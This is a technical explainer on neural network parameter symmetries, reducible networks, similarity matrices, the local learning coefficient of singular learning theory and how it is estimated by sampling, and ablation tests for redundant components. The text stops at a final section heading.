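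Spare neurons can also cancel one another. Two neurons with the same input weights and bias together contribute nothing if their output weights are 5 and −5, so their shared input weights can take any values. The same is true of larger groups whose output weights sum to zero, such as 1, 2 and −3.

In a less obvious case, several pairs of opposite neurons cancel because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z:

relu(x) − relu(−x) + relu(y) − relu(−y) − relu(x + y) + relu(−x − y) = 0

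No two of these six neurons are copies, but adding or removing the whole group does not change the function. The same identity explains why the network relu(s) − relu(s − 1), with s = x + y, has an extra equivalent network even though it has no spare neurons.

### A standard form for reducible networks

Balancing and sorting the neurons gives ordinary ReLU networks a standard form, but it fails when there are duplicates. The versions with t = 0.5 and t = 0.25 still have different weights afterwards, so a researcher must first merge or remove the spare neurons.

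Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, gives a complete procedure for tanh networks with one hidden layer. It relies on Sussmann's proof that such a network is reducible exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- a neuron has zero output weight;
- a neuron has zero input weights;
- two neurons have the same input weights and bias;
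- two neurons have input weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

The algorithm removes neurons that meet the first two conditions, adding any constant contribution to the output bias. It merges pairs that meet the last two by adding or subtracting their output weights. A merged neuron may end up with zero output weight, so the algorithm repeats these steps until no condition holds. It then flips signs to make the remaining input weights positive, and sorts the neurons by input weight and bias. Two networks of the same width compute the same function if and only if they end up with the same weights.

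Farrugia-Roberts also proves that spare neurons connect equivalent weight settings that would otherwise be separate. A tanh network with two neurons, both needed, has eight equivalent settings (two orders and four combinations of signs), all isolated from one another. Suppose the network has neurons A and B and gains an unused neuron C. C's input weights can gradually change to match A's without affecting the function, since C's output weight is zero. A's output weight can then shift gradually to C, which leaves A unused. A replaces B in the same way, and then B replaces C. A and B have now swapped places, and the function has stayed the same throughout.

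Farrugia-Roberts combines such moves to show that a path of straight segments connects any two equivalent parameter settings of a reducible tanh network while keeping the function unchanged. If the function needs at most half of the available neurons, seven segments are enough.

The exchange of A and B also works with ReLU. The loss rises along the straight line between the XOR network and its swapped version, but with a third neuron, a bent path connects them along which the loss stays at zero. Farrugia-Roberts expects individual paths of this kind to exist in deeper architectures too, though the full set of equivalent networks may no longer be connected.

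### Equal functions with different representations

A network's representation of a set of inputs is the values its hidden neurons take on those inputs. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience often summarise a representation in a similarity matrix, whose entry for two inputs is the inner product of their hidden values. They then compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by correlating the matrices' entries for pairs of different inputs.

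Theiss and colleagues prove that the symmetries they catalogue, which include all those described above, change a representation only through three operations and their inverses: adding a new neuron's values, duplicating an existing neuron's values, and scaling a neuron's values by a nonzero number. Reordering the neurons does not change the similarity matrix.

In the XOR network, the six similarities between different inputs are 0 for the three pairs that include (0, 0), and 1, 2 and 2 for the others. Adding the neuron relu(10 − 10x) with output weight zero doesn't change the function. But the neuron equals 10 on (0, 0) and (0, 1) and zero on the other two inputs, so it raises the similarity of that pair from 0 to 100. The correlation between the old and new similarities is about −0.4.

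To decide when two weight settings are equivalent, Theiss and colleagues look for quantities that none of these symmetries changes. For ReLU, the identity relu(z) = |z|/2 + z/2 separates each neuron's bend from its linear part. They add up the bends that lie on the same line and collect the linear parts in one remainder. For the XOR network this gives:

output = ½|x + y| − |x + y − 1| + (1 − ½(x + y))

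Two ReLU networks with one hidden layer, even of different widths, are equivalent if and only if they have the same coefficient for every line and the same remainder. Splitting h2 into two copies gives an equivalent network because the copies' contributions to the second coefficient, −t and −(1 − t), always add up to −1. A line is essential if its coefficient is not zero, and every equivalent network needs at least one neuron on each essential line. Neurons on other lines are auxiliary and can change the representation while their bends cancel.

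To find their six XOR solutions, Theiss and colleagues coded the inputs as −1 and 1 and trained 1,000 two-neuron networks, of which 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². They counted networks that differ only by permutations and rescalings as the same solution, and each solution accounted for 25 to 88 of the 296. The output depends only on the difference between the inputs in one of the two families, and only on their sum in the other. Up to a positive factor, the most common solution computes |y − x| − 1 in the first family and 1 − |x + y| in the second. Both expressions are positive when the inputs differ and negative when they match. The textbook network belongs to the second family.

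A network's similarity matrix may not reflect its function. Two-neuron networks from opposite families had nearly uncorrelated matrices. But when Theiss and colleagues widened the networks without changing what they computed, networks with exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated matrices, and networks with different functions could have highly correlated ones. In one case, they added a neuron from the opposite family with zero output weight, duplicated it and scaled up both copies until they dominated the matrix.

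Wider networks that compute the same function can have a wider range of correlations with a reference matrix, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. When the number of inputs P is at most one more than the input dimension, the limit is typically the full range, so a network can come arbitrarily close to a correlation of 1 or −1 with any reference matrix. This takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum, or 4,949 for 100 images.

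Choosing the equivalent weights with the smallest sum of squares, a rule Theiss and colleagues consider, can remove the ambiguity. The sum includes hidden biases but not the output bias. For ReLU networks, this rule gives a unique similarity matrix under two conditions. First, neurons on the essential lines must be able to produce the whole function, including the linear remainder, without auxiliary neurons or copies that partly cancel. Second, in a network with one output, the vectors of input weights and bias that define the essential lines must be linearly independent. With several outputs, this condition applies to the products of these vectors with the lines' output coefficients. Auxiliary neurons then have no effect on the matrix, and each essential line counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. All six XOR solutions meet both conditions, so each solution's matrix stays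 the same at every width from two neurons up.

Minimizing the sum of squared weights need not make the weights unique. In the duplicated XOR network, every t from 0 to 1 gives the same minimal sum and the same similarity matrix, once each neuron's input and output weights are balanced. At t = 3, the two copies partly cancel, and their part of the sum is five times as large. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squares, therefore discourages such cancellation but penalizes t = 0.5 and t = 0.25 equally. It also does not guarantee that training reaches the minimum.

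These results hold for networks with one hidden layer. Theiss and colleagues do not claim to list every function-preserving change for every activation, and they leave out changes that involve several layers.

### Equivalences that span several layers

With more than one hidden layer, a network can have extra freedom even without duplicate or unused neurons. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes bends in one layer that the next layer hides. Take two first-layer neurons, u = relu(x) and v = relu(y), and a second-layer neuron relu(u − v − 1). The second-layer neuron is active only where x is greater than 1, so the bend of u at x = 0 never affects its output. Replacing u with relu(x + 5) moves the bend to x = −5, and lowering the second-layer bias from −1 to −6 compensates. Any other shift works too, with a matching bias change, as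 long as the bend stays at or below x = 1.

This freedom exists whenever every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, negative weights from all the others and a negative bias. For networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that generic weights have extra equivalent settings in only two other situations. In the first, a second-layer neuron's weights and bias are all negative, so it is never active, because its inputs cannot be negative. In the second, a second-layer neuron's weights and bias are all positive, so it is always active and acts as a linear function.

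Unlike exact duplicates, these situations depend only on signs, so they occupy a positive share of all weight settings. That share shrinks quickly as the layers get wider. Bounds derived by Gegenfurtner and colleagues put the share of settings with no extra equivalents between 37.5% and 77% when both hidden layers have two neurons, and between 99.0% and 99.5% when both have ten.

In deeper networks, checking adjacent layers in pairs can miss equivalences. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that some networks with three hidden layers have extra symmetries even though each pair of consecutive layers has only the ordinary ones. This happens because earlier layers restrict the values that later layers receive. Suppose the second layer computes p = relu(u − 1) and q = relu(u + v − 1) from first-layer values u and v. These values are never negative, so q is at least as large as p, and a third-layer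 neuron relu(p − 2q − 1) never becomes active. An analysis of the second and third layers alone would miss that this neuron's weights are free, because it would allow inputs such as u = 10 and v = −9, which give p = 9 and q = 0 and activate the neuron.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) cites a proof that in tanh networks of any architecture, all redundancy comes from changes within single layers, but shows that such changes do not account for every equivalence between ReLU networks. It also identifies the larger set of symmetries that does.

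### Finding spare neurons in trained networks

Exact duplicates within one layer are easy to find. In *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023), Farrugia-Roberts sorts the neurons of a tanh network by input weights and bias, which puts copies next to each other and takes time proportional to h log h for h neurons. In a ReLU network, copies may differ in scale, so a researcher should first divide each neuron's input weights and bias by their norm and multiply its output weight by the same number.

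Such a search is unlikely to find much in most trained networks. Exactly reducible tanh networks have zero volume among all weight settings, so random starting weights almost never produce one, though training could still lead to one. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one to five hidden neurons on a regression task with two inputs. 10% to 30% of runs without biases ended with exact duplicates, compared with almost none of the runs with biases. Duplicating a neuron in a trained network creates a line of equal loss, like the family indexed by t. But on most such lines the loss falls in some direction off the line, so training moves away.

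Approximate duplicates matter more in practice than exact ones. A small change to the weights changes the function only a little, so a network close to a reducible one has approximate versions of the reducible network's free directions. These directions affect how quickly the loss rises around a solution. Farrugia-Roberts cites a 2021 study by Casper and colleagues, who found many neurons with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove or merge them with little effect on performance. It is an open question how far closeness to reducible networks explains the compressibility of trained networks in general.

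Farrugia-Roberts measures this closeness by allowing every weight to change by at most ε and asking how few neurons could then compute the resulting function. A greedy algorithm gives an upper bound on this number by removing neurons with nearly zero weights and merging those with similar input weights. Deciding whether a given number of neurons is enough is NP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work in every case, but networks found in practice may be easier.

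Two neurons can have similar input weights without either being spare. In networks with biases and smooth activations, Martinelli and colleagues found that training often leads to pairs of neurons whose input weights converge while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss falls so slowly along these paths that they look like ordinary flat solutions. Together, the two neurons approximate a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by the derivative of the activation.

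Merging such a pair can change the network's function. For example, 100·relu(s) − 100·relu(s − 0.01) is 0 for s below 0, rises steeply to 1 at s = 0.01 and stays at 1 after that. No single ReLU neuron can produce this step. The two biases differ by only 0.01, so an algorithm with that tolerance would merge the neurons. Their output weights would sum to zero, and the step would disappear. A researcher who merges near-duplicates should therefore compare the network's outputs before and after, including on inputs that fall between the two neurons' bends.

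## Measuring the degeneracy of the loss around a trained network

Near-duplicate and nearly unused neurons can make a network's loss rise very slowly in many directions. The learning coefficient from Watanabe's singular learning theory measures how slowly. It depends on the data and the function the network has learned, as well as on parameter symmetries.

### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version of Watanabe's coefficient for a single solution. Let w* be a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by at most ε. As ε approaches zero,

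V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A lower coefficient means more of the nearby weights have a low loss when ε is small, so the solution is more degenerate.

Watanabe used the coefficient to describe Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss on them. Only weights with an excess loss of around 1/n or less keep much of their probability, so the total probability near w* is roughly proportional to exp(−nL(w*)) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

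F ≈ n·L(w*) + λ·log n

The learner gives more probability to regions with lower free energy. If two solutions have the same loss and coefficients λ of 1/2 and 1, the region around the more degenerate one has about √n times as much probability, or 100 times as much for n = 10,000. A more degenerate solution can have lower free energy despite a higher loss. Suppose solution A has λ = 100, while solution B has λ = 50 but a loss that is 0.01 higher. Ignoring constants, B has the lower free energy until n reaches about 54,500, after which A does.

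In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models, therefore penalises a model in proportion to d. For singular models, Watanabe replaced d with 2λ.

### Four worked values

In these examples, w* is the origin, and the neighbourhood contains all weights between −1 and 1. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum, its rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss rises quadratically.

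| Loss | Region with loss at most ε | Volume | λ | Half the Hessian's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | Disc of radius √ε | πε | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | Strip around the line u = −v | about 4√ε | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | Interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| (uv)² | Cross around the two axes | √ε · (4 + 2·log(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 0 |

Half the rank of the Hessian equals λ when the loss is completely flat in all the remaining directions, as it is for (u + v)². In general, half the rank is only a lower bound on λ. For w⁴, the second derivative at zero is zero, so the rank is zero, just as it is for a constant loss.

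For (uv)², the loss is zero along both axes. The Hessian at the origin is therefore zero, which suggests that both weights are free. But each is free only while the other stays at zero. With δ = √ε, the area in which |uv| ≤ δ is

4·(δ + ∫ from δ to 1 of (δ/u) du) = 4δ·(1 + log(1/δ))

which equals the volume in the table. The exponent is 1/2, the same as at other points on the axes, where the Hessian has rank 1. The crossing adds only the logarithm, with m = 2. The logarithm can still matter at realistic values of ε. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the cross has an area of about 0.032, while the strip around u = −v has an area of 0.004.

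For more complicated losses, computing λ requires a change of coordinates that turns the loss into a product of powers near each point. For a product such as u^(2j)·v^(2k), λ is the smaller of 1/(2j) and 1/(2k). Finding these coordinates is usually intractable for neural networks.

### How symmetries change the coefficient

Permuting neurons does not change the exponent. The n! orderings of a layer of n distinct neurons are separate points in weight space. Counting the volume around all of them multiplies V(ε) by n! but does not change how fast V(ε) shrinks with ε. In any case, the local coefficient describes the volume around only one of these points.

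A continuous symmetry lowers the exponent λ, because the loss is constant along it. If the loss is constant along k of the d dimensions and rises quadratically along all the others, then λ = (d − k)/2, so each constant dimension lowers λ by 1/2. For GPT-2 small, the 1,179,648 known symmetry directions lower the largest possible λ by 589,824.

The true coefficient can be lower than this count suggests. Consider a network with three weights, f = a(w1·x1 + w2·x2), whose inputs are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. If the target function is t1·x1 + t2·x2, the mean squared error is

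L = (a·w1 − t1)² + (a·w2 − t2)²

Multiplying w1 and w2 by a nonzero number and dividing a by it leaves the function unchanged, so there is one symmetry direction. For the target x1, the solutions satisfy w1 = 1/a and w2 = 0. They form a curve along which only the scale changes, and λ = (3 − 1)/2 = 1, as expected for three parameters and one symmetry direction.

For a target of zero, the loss becomes a²(w1² + w2²). At solutions with a = 0, w1 and w2 can take any value, because the network multiplies their contribution by zero. Only changing a raises the loss, so λ is 1/2. The additional freedom comes from the target, since the architecture and its rescaling symmetry are the same as before. At the origin, rescaling moves none of the weights, so the symmetry count would give 3/2, but λ is again 1/2.

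Dong and Cheng exclude such points from their "regular set". At weights in this set, the function stays the same to first order only along symmetry directions. The symmetry count is therefore correct there for a loss that measures squared distance from the network's own function over sufficiently varied inputs.

### Equal loss, equal outputs and equal functions

The coefficient depends on what the loss compares. Equal loss is a weaker condition than equal outputs on the training data, which is weaker than equal outputs on all inputs.

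Weights with equal loss can give different outputs. Suppose a model with one weight, θ, outputs cos θ on one training example and sin θ on the other, and both targets are 0. The mean squared error is 1/2 for every θ, so the volume does not shrink as ε does, and the exponent is 0. Yet every small change in θ changes the outputs. Singular learning theory usually excludes such cases by assuming that all the best weights give the same probability distribution. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable their version of this assumption is for real data.

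The behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues avoids the problem:

L_B(w) = average over training inputs x of ‖f_w(x) − f_w*(x)‖²

In the one-weight model, the behavioural loss is 1 − cos θ around θ = 0, or about θ²/2, so the coefficient is 1/2. The behavioural loss also has a minimum at w* by construction, so researchers can use it for a network whose training stopped before the ordinary loss reached a minimum.

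The coefficient of the behavioural loss can be lower than that of the training loss when a network cannot fit its data, although Bushnaq and colleagues state that it never is. For example, a model might output w² on a single example whose target is −1. Its training loss is then (w² + 1)², which rises like 2w² from its minimum at w = 0 and so has a coefficient of 1/2. Its behavioural loss is w⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4. Equal outputs imply equal training loss, but small differences in output can raise the training loss faster than the behavioural loss.

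The XOR network shows the difference between matching outputs on the data and computing the same function. Near its weights, the outputs for the four binary inputs can vary independently. The volume of weights that keep all four within about √ε of their targets is therefore proportional to (√ε)⁴ = ε², so λ is 2. If the inputs instead cover the whole plane, the same network with the same weights has only the two rescalings free, and the behavioural loss has a coefficient of (9 − 2)/2 = 3.5.

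### Choosing a loss scale

The limit as ε approaches zero counts every direction in which the loss rises quadratically, however slight the rise. Trained networks contain small imperfections, so Bushnaq and colleagues propose to measure the exponent at a chosen ε instead:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

They define the effective parameter count as twice this value when it is computed with the behavioural loss. They conjecture that a description with no redundancy would need this many parameters to capture the network's behaviour up to differences of size ε.

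Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with one weight and a small constant c. The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴, so the behaviour changes when ε is near c⁴:

- For ε much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates. The volume is about 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is about 1/4.
- For ε much smaller than c⁴, the quadratic term dominates. The volume is about 2ε^(1/2)/c, and λ(ε) is about 1/2.

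The paper gives the threshold as c^(1/4), but it should be c⁴. For c = 0.1, the correct threshold is 0.0001, whereas the printed one is about 0.56. At ε = 0.01, the exact value of λ(ε) is 0.26, close to 1/4, although the printed threshold would imply 1/2. As ε falls, the effective parameter count of this one-weight model rises from about 1/2 to 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not fix a value for ε. They suggest choosing it to suit the question being studied, for example based on how much the loss varies between networks trained from different random starts.

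### Sources of free directions inside the network

Bushnaq and colleagues also trace some free directions to the network's internal structure.

The activations in a layer are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, is zero on every training input. Adding any multiple of those weights to the incoming weights of a neuron in the next layer then leaves the training loss unchanged. Each such dependence therefore gives one free direction in weight space per neuron in the next layer.

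*Dependent gradients.* The derivatives of the output with respect to the neurons' inputs can also be linearly dependent. Opposite changes to the neurons' incoming weights then cancel to first order. This gives the Hessian zero eigenvalues, but the loss may still rise at higher order. The XOR network with a duplicate neuron has both kinds of dependence.

Some ReLU neurons may be *synchronised*, meaning that they are active on exactly the same training inputs. On those inputs the group acts like a linear layer, so we can mix the neurons' values and undo the mixing in the next layer. A group of k such neurons has up to k² free directions, of which k are ordinary rescalings. Similarly, two attention heads with the same attention pattern on all the data can exchange parts of their value vectors. With heads of size 64, this adds as many as 2·64² = 8,192 free directions.

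Exact dependence is unlikely in a real network, but approximate dependence is enough at a given loss scale ε. A direction in a layer's activations counts as nearly free when the activations' typical size along it, measured on the data, is below about √ε. The counts can overlap, so their sum may include the same freedom twice.

This list is incomplete, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim otherwise. On the four binary inputs, the XOR network has no dependent activations or gradients, and its two neurons are not synchronised. The list therefore accounts for the two rescalings but not for the three free directions that come from having only four data points.

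Most of these directions are degenerate only on the training data and may affect the network's output on new inputs. Weight decay reduces this risk when the degeneracy comes from dependent activations. It pushes weights that have no effect on the training outputs towards zero, so variation absent from the training data has little effect on the network's output.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

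For a large network, no one can measure V(ε) directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the trained weights w* from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n

and compute

estimate = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The first term of the exponent makes weights with a low loss more likely, and the second keeps the samples close to w*. To see why the estimate works, suppose that V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ and ignore the second term. The excess loss of a sample then has a probability density proportional to ε^(λ−1)·exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ.

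This also shows that the estimate reflects a particular loss scale, about λ/(nβ), and not the limit of zero. For a million training examples, nβ is about 72,000. The pull towards w* adds a second scale. If the loss rises as h·w² in some direction, this direction should add 1/2 to the estimate, but with the pull it adds only

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ/2)

With γ = 1 and a million examples, the contribution falls to 1/4 when h is about 7·10⁻⁶, and flatter directions add even less.

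The samples usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights a little towards lower loss on a small batch of data and towards w*, then adds random noise. Lau and colleagues describe what goes wrong when the settings are poor:

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The samples don't spread out enough, so the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high or undefined |
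| Number of steps | The average loss is still rising, so the estimate is too low | Wasted computation |
| Strength of the pull, γ | The samples may drift to a region of lower loss and give a negative estimate | The pull drowns out the shape of the loss |

They recommend a γ between 1 and 10 and discard the early samples, up to 90% of them in their own experiments. They also suggest keeping the acceptance rate (the share of steps that an error-correcting version of the algorithm would accept) between 0.9 and 0.95. Their advice to increase the step size when the rate is too low appears to be reversed, because a low rate indicates large numerical errors, which a larger step would make worse.

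The true coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights that preserves the loss, such as rescaling ReLU neurons. These changes can alter the volume at a fixed ε and the pull towards w*, so researchers should also test an estimate from a large network by applying a random symmetry and measuring again.

### Tests of the estimates

Researchers can check the method on deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation function, because mathematicians have worked out their exact coefficients. Lau and colleagues found that the estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million weights. However, they compared each estimate with the lowest coefficient of any solution, and the solution they sampled around could have had a higher coefficient.

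Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by constructing solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate. They compared five sampling algorithms. Each was accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD came close to the right average, many of its runs diverged. Plain SGLD was accurate for typical solutions but consistently underestimated the coefficients of the most degenerate ones. Two variants that adapt the step to each weight's gradients, based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, worked over a wider range of step sizes but overestimated the coefficients of typical solutions. A difference between two estimates can therefore come partly from the sampler.

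No theorem guarantees that these algorithms sample correctly from such networks. Existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss grows, and in deep linear networks it grows faster. Hitchcock and Hoogland call it an open theoretical problem to explain why local sampling succeeds.

For other networks, researchers rarely know the true value and mostly compare estimates with one another. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

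### Results from language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used compression as an independent check on estimates for large language models. They studied Pythia, a public family of language models, at up to 6.9 billion parameters and at many points in training. At each point, they measured how far they could compress the model before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Their methods included quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorization, which replaces weight matrices with products of smaller ones.

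Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress. For quantization, the relation between the estimate and the number of bits was linear over much of training. A theorem by Urdshals and colleagues gives a reason to expect some connection. They prove that, under certain assumptions, one can describe a model together with n data points using about λ·log n more units of information than the best possible code for the data alone. The experiments support using the estimates to compare models and checkpoints, but they do not establish that any particular estimate is the true coefficient, which remains unknown for large transformers.

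Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked the coefficients of single attention heads during the training of a four-layer transformer without MLP layers. The RMSProp variant of SGLD gave consistent curves, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp variant returned undefined values, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. A smooth curve from plain SGLD is therefore weak evidence that the sampling worked.

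### Comparing inputs with the loss kernel

The coefficient summarises the whole neighbourhood in one number. Adam and colleagues use the same kind of samples to find which inputs have losses that respond to the same changes in the weights. They record the loss on each input at each sampled setting of the weights, then compute the covariance between the losses for each pair of inputs. The resulting matrix is the loss kernel. A high value means the same changes to the weights tend to raise the loss on both inputs.

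If two tasks use separate weights and the loss is the sum of their losses, the covariance between them should be zero. Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer they trained to add and divide modulo 97, with separate vocabularies for the two tasks. The covariances between additions and divisions were close to zero, while the covariances within each task were much larger. A two-dimensional map based on the kernel showed one cluster for each task and a small extra cluster for divisions of zero.

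They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 photographs. The kernel separated animals from objects and grouped dogs, birds and musical instruments, which broadly agrees with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. This structure was absent at the start of training, and broad groups appeared before finer ones.

Two inputs can share part of a network even when their covariance is zero. In the XOR network, small changes to the weights can shift the four outputs independently, so with enough samples at a low loss scale and a weak pull, the covariances between the four inputs are close to zero. Yet the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 1) both depend on h1. Adam and colleagues do not know how their transformer carries out the two arithmetic tasks, so they describe their result only as consistent with separate mechanisms.

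### Criticisms of the theory and replies

Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise (perform well on new data). A network can usually fit its training data with many functions, most of which would generalise badly, so an explanation must show why training finds a simple one. But a low coefficient does not imply a simple function. Skalse's example is an overparameterised polynomial model that favours a needlessly complicated polynomial.

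Lau and colleagues accept this point and offer an even smaller example, a model with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f = w⁸·f1 + (1 − w⁸)·f2

Here f1 is a simple function and f2 is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, the model differs from f2 by an amount proportional to w⁸, so the squared error is proportional to w¹⁶ and the coefficient is 1/16. Near w = 1, the squared error for f1 is quadratic, so the coefficient is 1/2. This model therefore favours the lookup table. The coefficient measures how precisely a particular model's weights must be set to produce a function, not how simple the function is. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that the coefficient and the function's simplicity are more closely related in neural networks.

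In the discussion of Skalse's post, the mathematician Daniel Murfet separates two questions. He thinks the theory comes close to answering how models with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but agrees that it does not answer why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He sees the theory's present value mainly in studying sudden changes during training. Skalse accepts the distinction and also expects the theory to be useful there. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggests that authors should begin by stating the gap between what people want and what the theory currently offers.

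A second objection concerns the limit of infinite data, in which a Bayesian learner concentrates on the most degenerate solutions, such as the crossing point of (uv)². This concentration can be extremely slow. The central square, where both weights are between −0.1 and 0.1, contains about 42% of the low-loss area at ε = 10⁻⁶ and still only about 81% at ε = 10⁻²⁰. Watanabe's theorems also assume that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The kink in ReLU violates this assumption. Skalse considers this harmless by itself, because smooth functions can approximate ReLU, but thinks that combining it with the infinite-data limit may cause problems.

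*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (Vaintrob, 2025) develops the argument about scale. Exact degeneracy that doesn't come from symmetries is fragile, because almost any small error in the assumed loss adds quadratic terms. For example, the loss w⁴ has a learning coefficient of 1/4, but adding c²w² raises the coefficient in the limit of infinite data to 1/2 for any nonzero c, however small. With many weights, reaching this limit may require an exponentially large amount of data.

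One of Vaintrob's examples is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. The theory gives a clear prediction if some singular values of the target matrix are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks the singular values often decline gradually, roughly as a power law, and Vaintrob argues that setting the small ones to zero gives a wrong prediction even to first order. He still values the sampling experiments, but thinks they measure a thermodynamic quantity similar to heat capacity and do not depend on the singular limit. The finite-ε coefficient of Bushnaq and colleagues fits this reading, since it describes the loss at the chosen scale whether or not the degeneracy is exact.

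The remaining dispute is whether the theory applies to real training, which uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than Bayesian updating. SGD estimates each step from a small batch of data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which favours the theory, acknowledges that most of its results concern Bayesian learning and that SGD need not find the most probable weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that real training probably does not sample from the Bayesian distribution, in part because SGD departs from that distribution at small scales. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) directly studies how degeneracy affects SGD, with small learning rates and fixed data, but notes that networks with non-analytic activations would need a separate theory.

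Skalse criticizes the theory on other grounds but considers gradient descent close enough to Bayesian sampling in practice. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) takes an intermediate position, that SGD late in training resembles Bayesian sampling restricted to the regions SGD can reach. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) defends using the theory by citing a series of experiments on networks trained with SGD.

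The objection matters most for claims about why training reached a solution. An estimate of the coefficient describes the loss around the final weights, whatever process found them, so it doesn't show whether training favours low coefficients. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to the stages of SGD training as a conjecture.

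## Testing whether several components do the same job

Many nearby settings of the weights can give a low loss even if no component can do another's job. To test for functional redundancy, researchers keep the weights fixed and ablate components. Ablating them one at a time is not enough, because a small effect can have several causes. The component may do only part of the job. Another component may already do the same job, or may take it over after the ablation. Or a later component that normally counteracts the ablated one may stop doing so, which offsets part of the ablation's effect.

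### Four arrangements of two components

Let A and B be two components. The variable a is 1 while A is intact and 0 after a researcher ablates it, and b likewise describes B. The table gives a simple rule for each arrangement and shows how far the output falls below its intact value. In the last column, the researcher ablates A and freezes B at the output it had in the intact network.

| Arrangement | Output | Without A | Without B | Without both | Without A, B frozen |
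|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work | a/2 + b/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each sufficient | the larger of a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | a + b(1 − a) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Standing opposition | a − 0.7ab | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

Only the "each sufficient" and "backup" cases are functional redundancy. In both, ablating either component alone has no effect, and ablating both removes the whole output. Ablating A while freezing B at the level it has when A works distinguishes the two cases. A backup is inactive at that level and can't take over, so the output is lost, whereas it survives if each component is sufficient.

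Suppose that, in a case of standing opposition, A contributes 1 and B cancels 0.7 of it, so the intact output is 0.3. Ablating A leaves B nothing to cancel, so the output falls by only 0.3, to zero. B cannot do A's job, although the small drop makes it look as if B had made up for 0.7 of the loss. Ablating B alone raises the output to 1, which ablating a spare would not do.

If ablating two components together has a larger effect than the sum of their single effects, this shows that they interact, but not that either could replace the other. When components share work, the joint effect equals the sum. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes departures from this sum as the signature of redundancy, but standing opposition also produces them. In that case, the single effects sum to −0.4 and the joint effect is 0.3.

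The effect of ablating components together should be compared with the sum of their individual effects, not the average. In small transformers trained to sort, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that ablating certain components individually lowered accuracy by a mean of 3.1 percentage points over ten training runs, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. Fourteen components that did different parts of the work, at 3.1 points each, would also lower accuracy by about 43 points together.

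Joint ablation requires a guess about which components belong together. Restoring components can avoid that guess. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares noising, which starts from an intact run and corrupts parts of it, with denoising, which starts from a corrupted run and restores parts. Noising cannot recover a complete OR gate, in which any one input is enough, because when one input is corrupted the others maintain the output. Denoising can recover the whole gate, because restoring any one input brings back the output, but it misses complete AND gates, in which every input is necessary. Both methods recover components whose contributions simply add up.

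### The arrangements in the XOR network

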